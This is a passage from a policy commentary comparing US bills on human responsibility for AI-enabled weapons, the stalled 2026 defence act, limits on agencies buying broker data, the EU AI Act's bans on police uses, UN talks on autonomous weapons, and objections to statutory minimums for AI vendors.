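The House text leaves most of the substance to the Pentagon. The Senate draft goes much further and sets a more definite minimum, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary from the research group LawAI. But the Senate draft does not mention the directive's existing waiver, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive. The waiver lets the Pentagon skip senior review when there is an urgent military need.

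U.S. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), guarantees human responsibility only "when appropriate given system design", so the Pentagon could argue that a weapon built to work alone needs less of it.

U.S. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, is the strictest of these on weapons. It would make one commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks, however much AI contributed. It would also require weapons to comply with the Pentagon's AI ethics principles as they stood on 1 January 2025, so the Pentagon could not loosen the requirement by revising the principles.

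Suppose a commander sends drones to destroy any armoured vehicle in a valley over the next two hours, and the enemy jams their radios after ten minutes. Under Schiff's bill, the drones could then attack only vehicles that a person had already selected. The Coons–Reed bill mainly requires that a weapon keep to the time and area its commander intended, so the drones could probably go on choosing vehicles for the full two hours. Schiff's rule prevents more mistakes, but it also gives an enemy with a cheap jammer a way to stop the attack.

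The choice between "judgment" and "control" would also affect OpenAI's existing contract, because its clause on autonomous weapons applies only where a rule requires human *control*. If Congress adopted Schiff's wording, that clause would become stricter without renegotiation, whereas the committee's wording might leave it unchanged.

### Where the bill stands

The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, and that House Republicans had arranged to attach it to a disputed bill on voter identification. Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version on 14 July, also because of the war, when the vote to take it up was 50 to 46, short of the 60 needed. Kelly voted against the bill in committee even though it contained his own amendment.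 The rules on AI depend on these votes, though none of them was about AI.

By September the Senate had not debated its bill, and POGO (2026), a group that monitors government spending, expected that negotiators from the two chambers might work from the committee's version. The act was not yet law in mid-November, when the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of a spending bill, still cited it by its bill number. Congress usually settles the final text in December. Any bill it has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must start again.

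Democrats, who won both chambers in November, take control that day. Gillibrand, Kelly, Schiff and Slotkin all have terms that run to at least 2029, and their June bills are the best guide to what the new majority might try. A separate ban would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber, and his June order pushes the Pentagon in the opposite direction. A clause in next year's defence act has a better chance, because presidents rarely veto a military funding bill over one provision.

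### Buying data that would otherwise need a warrant

Congress could also restrict the data instead of the models. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop police and intelligence agencies from buying records from brokers if they would otherwise need a court order to obtain them. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2025 Montana became the first state to restrict its police in this way.

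Banning agencies from buying the records has an advantage over rules on AI, because the ban applies whether an agency analyses those records with Claude, an open-weight model or human clerks. It would also make "any lawful use" a stricter term for every vendor at once. The main argument against it is that foreign governments and private companies could still buy records that the American government could not. One reply is that American police, unlike a foreign government, can arrest Americans at home.

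The 2024 act would leave a gap in the phone-records example because it covers law enforcement and intelligence agencies. It would bind the National Security Agency but perhaps not another Pentagon office. In 2023 the House added a limit on the Pentagon's own purchases to that year's defence bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final text. The Senate's surveillance clause could also be dropped this year.

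### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union already has binding limits on some police uses. Since February 2025 the AI Act has prohibited:

- building facial recognition databases by copying faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
- sorting people by race, political opinions or similar traits inferred from biometric data;
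- live facial recognition and other remote biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions.

The last ban has exceptions for finding missing people, victims of crimes such as kidnapping, and suspects in listed serious crimes, and for responding to terrorism and imminent threats to life. To use an exception, police need a national law that allows it and, normally, prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. The Act regulates matching faces in recorded footage but does not ban it.

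The Act forbids anyone to sell or use a system for the first three purposes. The ban on live identification covers only police use, so a vendor may sell the software and the police force is responsible for complying. A company that breaks a ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission expects vendors of general-purpose models to build in safeguards against foreseeable prohibited uses and to exclude those uses in their contracts. The Act also requires vendors to describe their acceptable-use policies in the technical documents they keep for regulators and give to companies building on their models. It does not specify what those policies must forbid beyond what the law already prohibits. A vendor could therefore comply with a short policy, as long as it blocks the prohibited practices.

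The Act's exemption for military, defence and national security uses depends on what a system is used for, regardless of who uses it. City police who want to run live facial recognition at a demonstration need an approved purpose, such as finding a named terrorism suspect. A domestic intelligence service that ran the same software on the same cameras solely for national security would fall outside the Act, although the European Convention on Human Rights would still apply. If a vendor sells one system for both purposes, the Act covers it.

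The Act therefore sets no minimum for European vendors on the uses that divided Anthropic and the Pentagon. A company that sells targeting software to a European army must follow national law and the law of war, but any stricter limit depends on its own policy and contracts, as in the United States.

### The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven voluntary principles. In 2023 they told a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. They did not decide whether the agreement would be binding.

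The group's draft would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, such as those that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. For other weapons, it would require human judgment and control suited to the situation, for instance through limits on the targets, area and length of an attack. A two-hour drone swarm attack on tanks might therefore be legal in an empty valley but not in a town.

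Twelve years of talks had produced principles and a draft but no binding rule when the review conference met. The forum decides by consensus, so any one of its more than 120 members can block a treaty. Supporters of a treaty have also used the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In November 2025 a General Assembly committee voted 156 to 5 for a resolution urging progress towards negotiations. Russia and the United States voted against it, although the United States had supported a similar resolution a year before. A General Assembly treaty without them would leave out two of the armies most likely to use such weapons.

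Other AI treaties do not fill the gap. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, excludes national defence and does not require its parties to apply it to national security work.

A treaty would bind governments, but it would bind vendors only through national laws that implemented it. It could still help vendors directly in Europe, because a precise ban on some autonomous weapons would bring vendors' joint refusals within the European Commission's exception for treaty bans that are not enforced.

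### Objections and replies

#### Rivals abroad may ignore the rules

A country that restricts its own weapons may face an enemy that does not. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that they would leave the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined. A strict rule on autonomous weapons could lose support in the same way if a war began.

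The objection does not apply to limits on domestic surveillance, because an army gains no advantage over a rival by tracking its own country's residents. It is also weaker for nuclear launch. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents both affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a statutory ban would write that shared position into law. For other weapons, the Senate draft deals with the problem mainly by permitting most of them. Its rules on testing and stopping a malfunctioning weapon protect the army that uses it as well as civilians.

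#### Definitions become outdated

A law passed in 2026 has to describe systems that engineers will build in 2030. Schiff's bill covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets on their own, while the Pentagon's directive covers those that can select *and* engage them. Because of the word "or", the bill would cover software that only identifies targets for a person to attack. Schiff may have intended that, but the wording would also cover a good deal of ordinary equipment. The AI Act's ban on predicting crimes is too narrow because it contains the word "solely", the same loophole as in OpenAI's policy.

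Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a detailed law on autonomous weapons could expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to revise it. But a deadlocked Congress could let it expire by doing nothing, and this summer's Senate vote shows how easily a dispute about something else can cause a deadlock. It would be safer for the law to define the harm, such as tracking residents without a warrant, and leave technical standards to rules that the Pentagon must publish and update.

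#### Secrecy blocks enforcement

People cannot sue over surveillance they do not know about. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to warrantless surveillance because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that the government had intercepted, or was about to intercept, their communications. Allison-Hope and Levine argue in *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of ‘All Lawful Use’* (2026) that a government can even signal that it does not intend to follow its own laws. In the two-vendor example, either problem lowers *q*.

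Congress has set some minimum requirements in three recent defence acts. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the acts require the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, to report each year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves, and to give written notice within 30 days of waiving the directive. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason for the waiver. They note that the Pentagon need not tell Congress if a waiver outlasts its expected term, a gap that Congress could easily close. Through these reports, legislators learn what the Pentagon chooses to tell them. Both the Senate draft and Schiff's bill would require records of target selection, which would let inspectors with clearance check the reports against what happened.

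#### The minimum may become the maximum

Once a law sets a limit, a customer can refuse to accept a stricter one. The Pentagon already does this with its any-lawful-use clause, and the General Services Administration has proposed a similar clause for civilian agencies. A weak statute could leave a vendor with a stricter policy worse off, because officials could argue that Congress had considered the question and chosen a lower standard. Allison-Hope and Levine add that a company that accepts "all lawful use" from the US government will find it harder to refuse the same terms from governments whose laws protect people less. They recommend international human rights standards as the reference point, but these are also general, so a vendor would have to decide what they require in each case.

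Congress could reduce the danger by adding two rules to the statute. One would state that vendors may set stricter limits, as California may for car exhaust. The other would bar agencies from using a supply-chain-risk designation against a company for openly refusing a contract term. The D.C. Circuit's majority held that the 2018 Act allows this, and only Congress or a higher ruling can change that. Neither rule would require the Pentagon to buy from a strict vendor.
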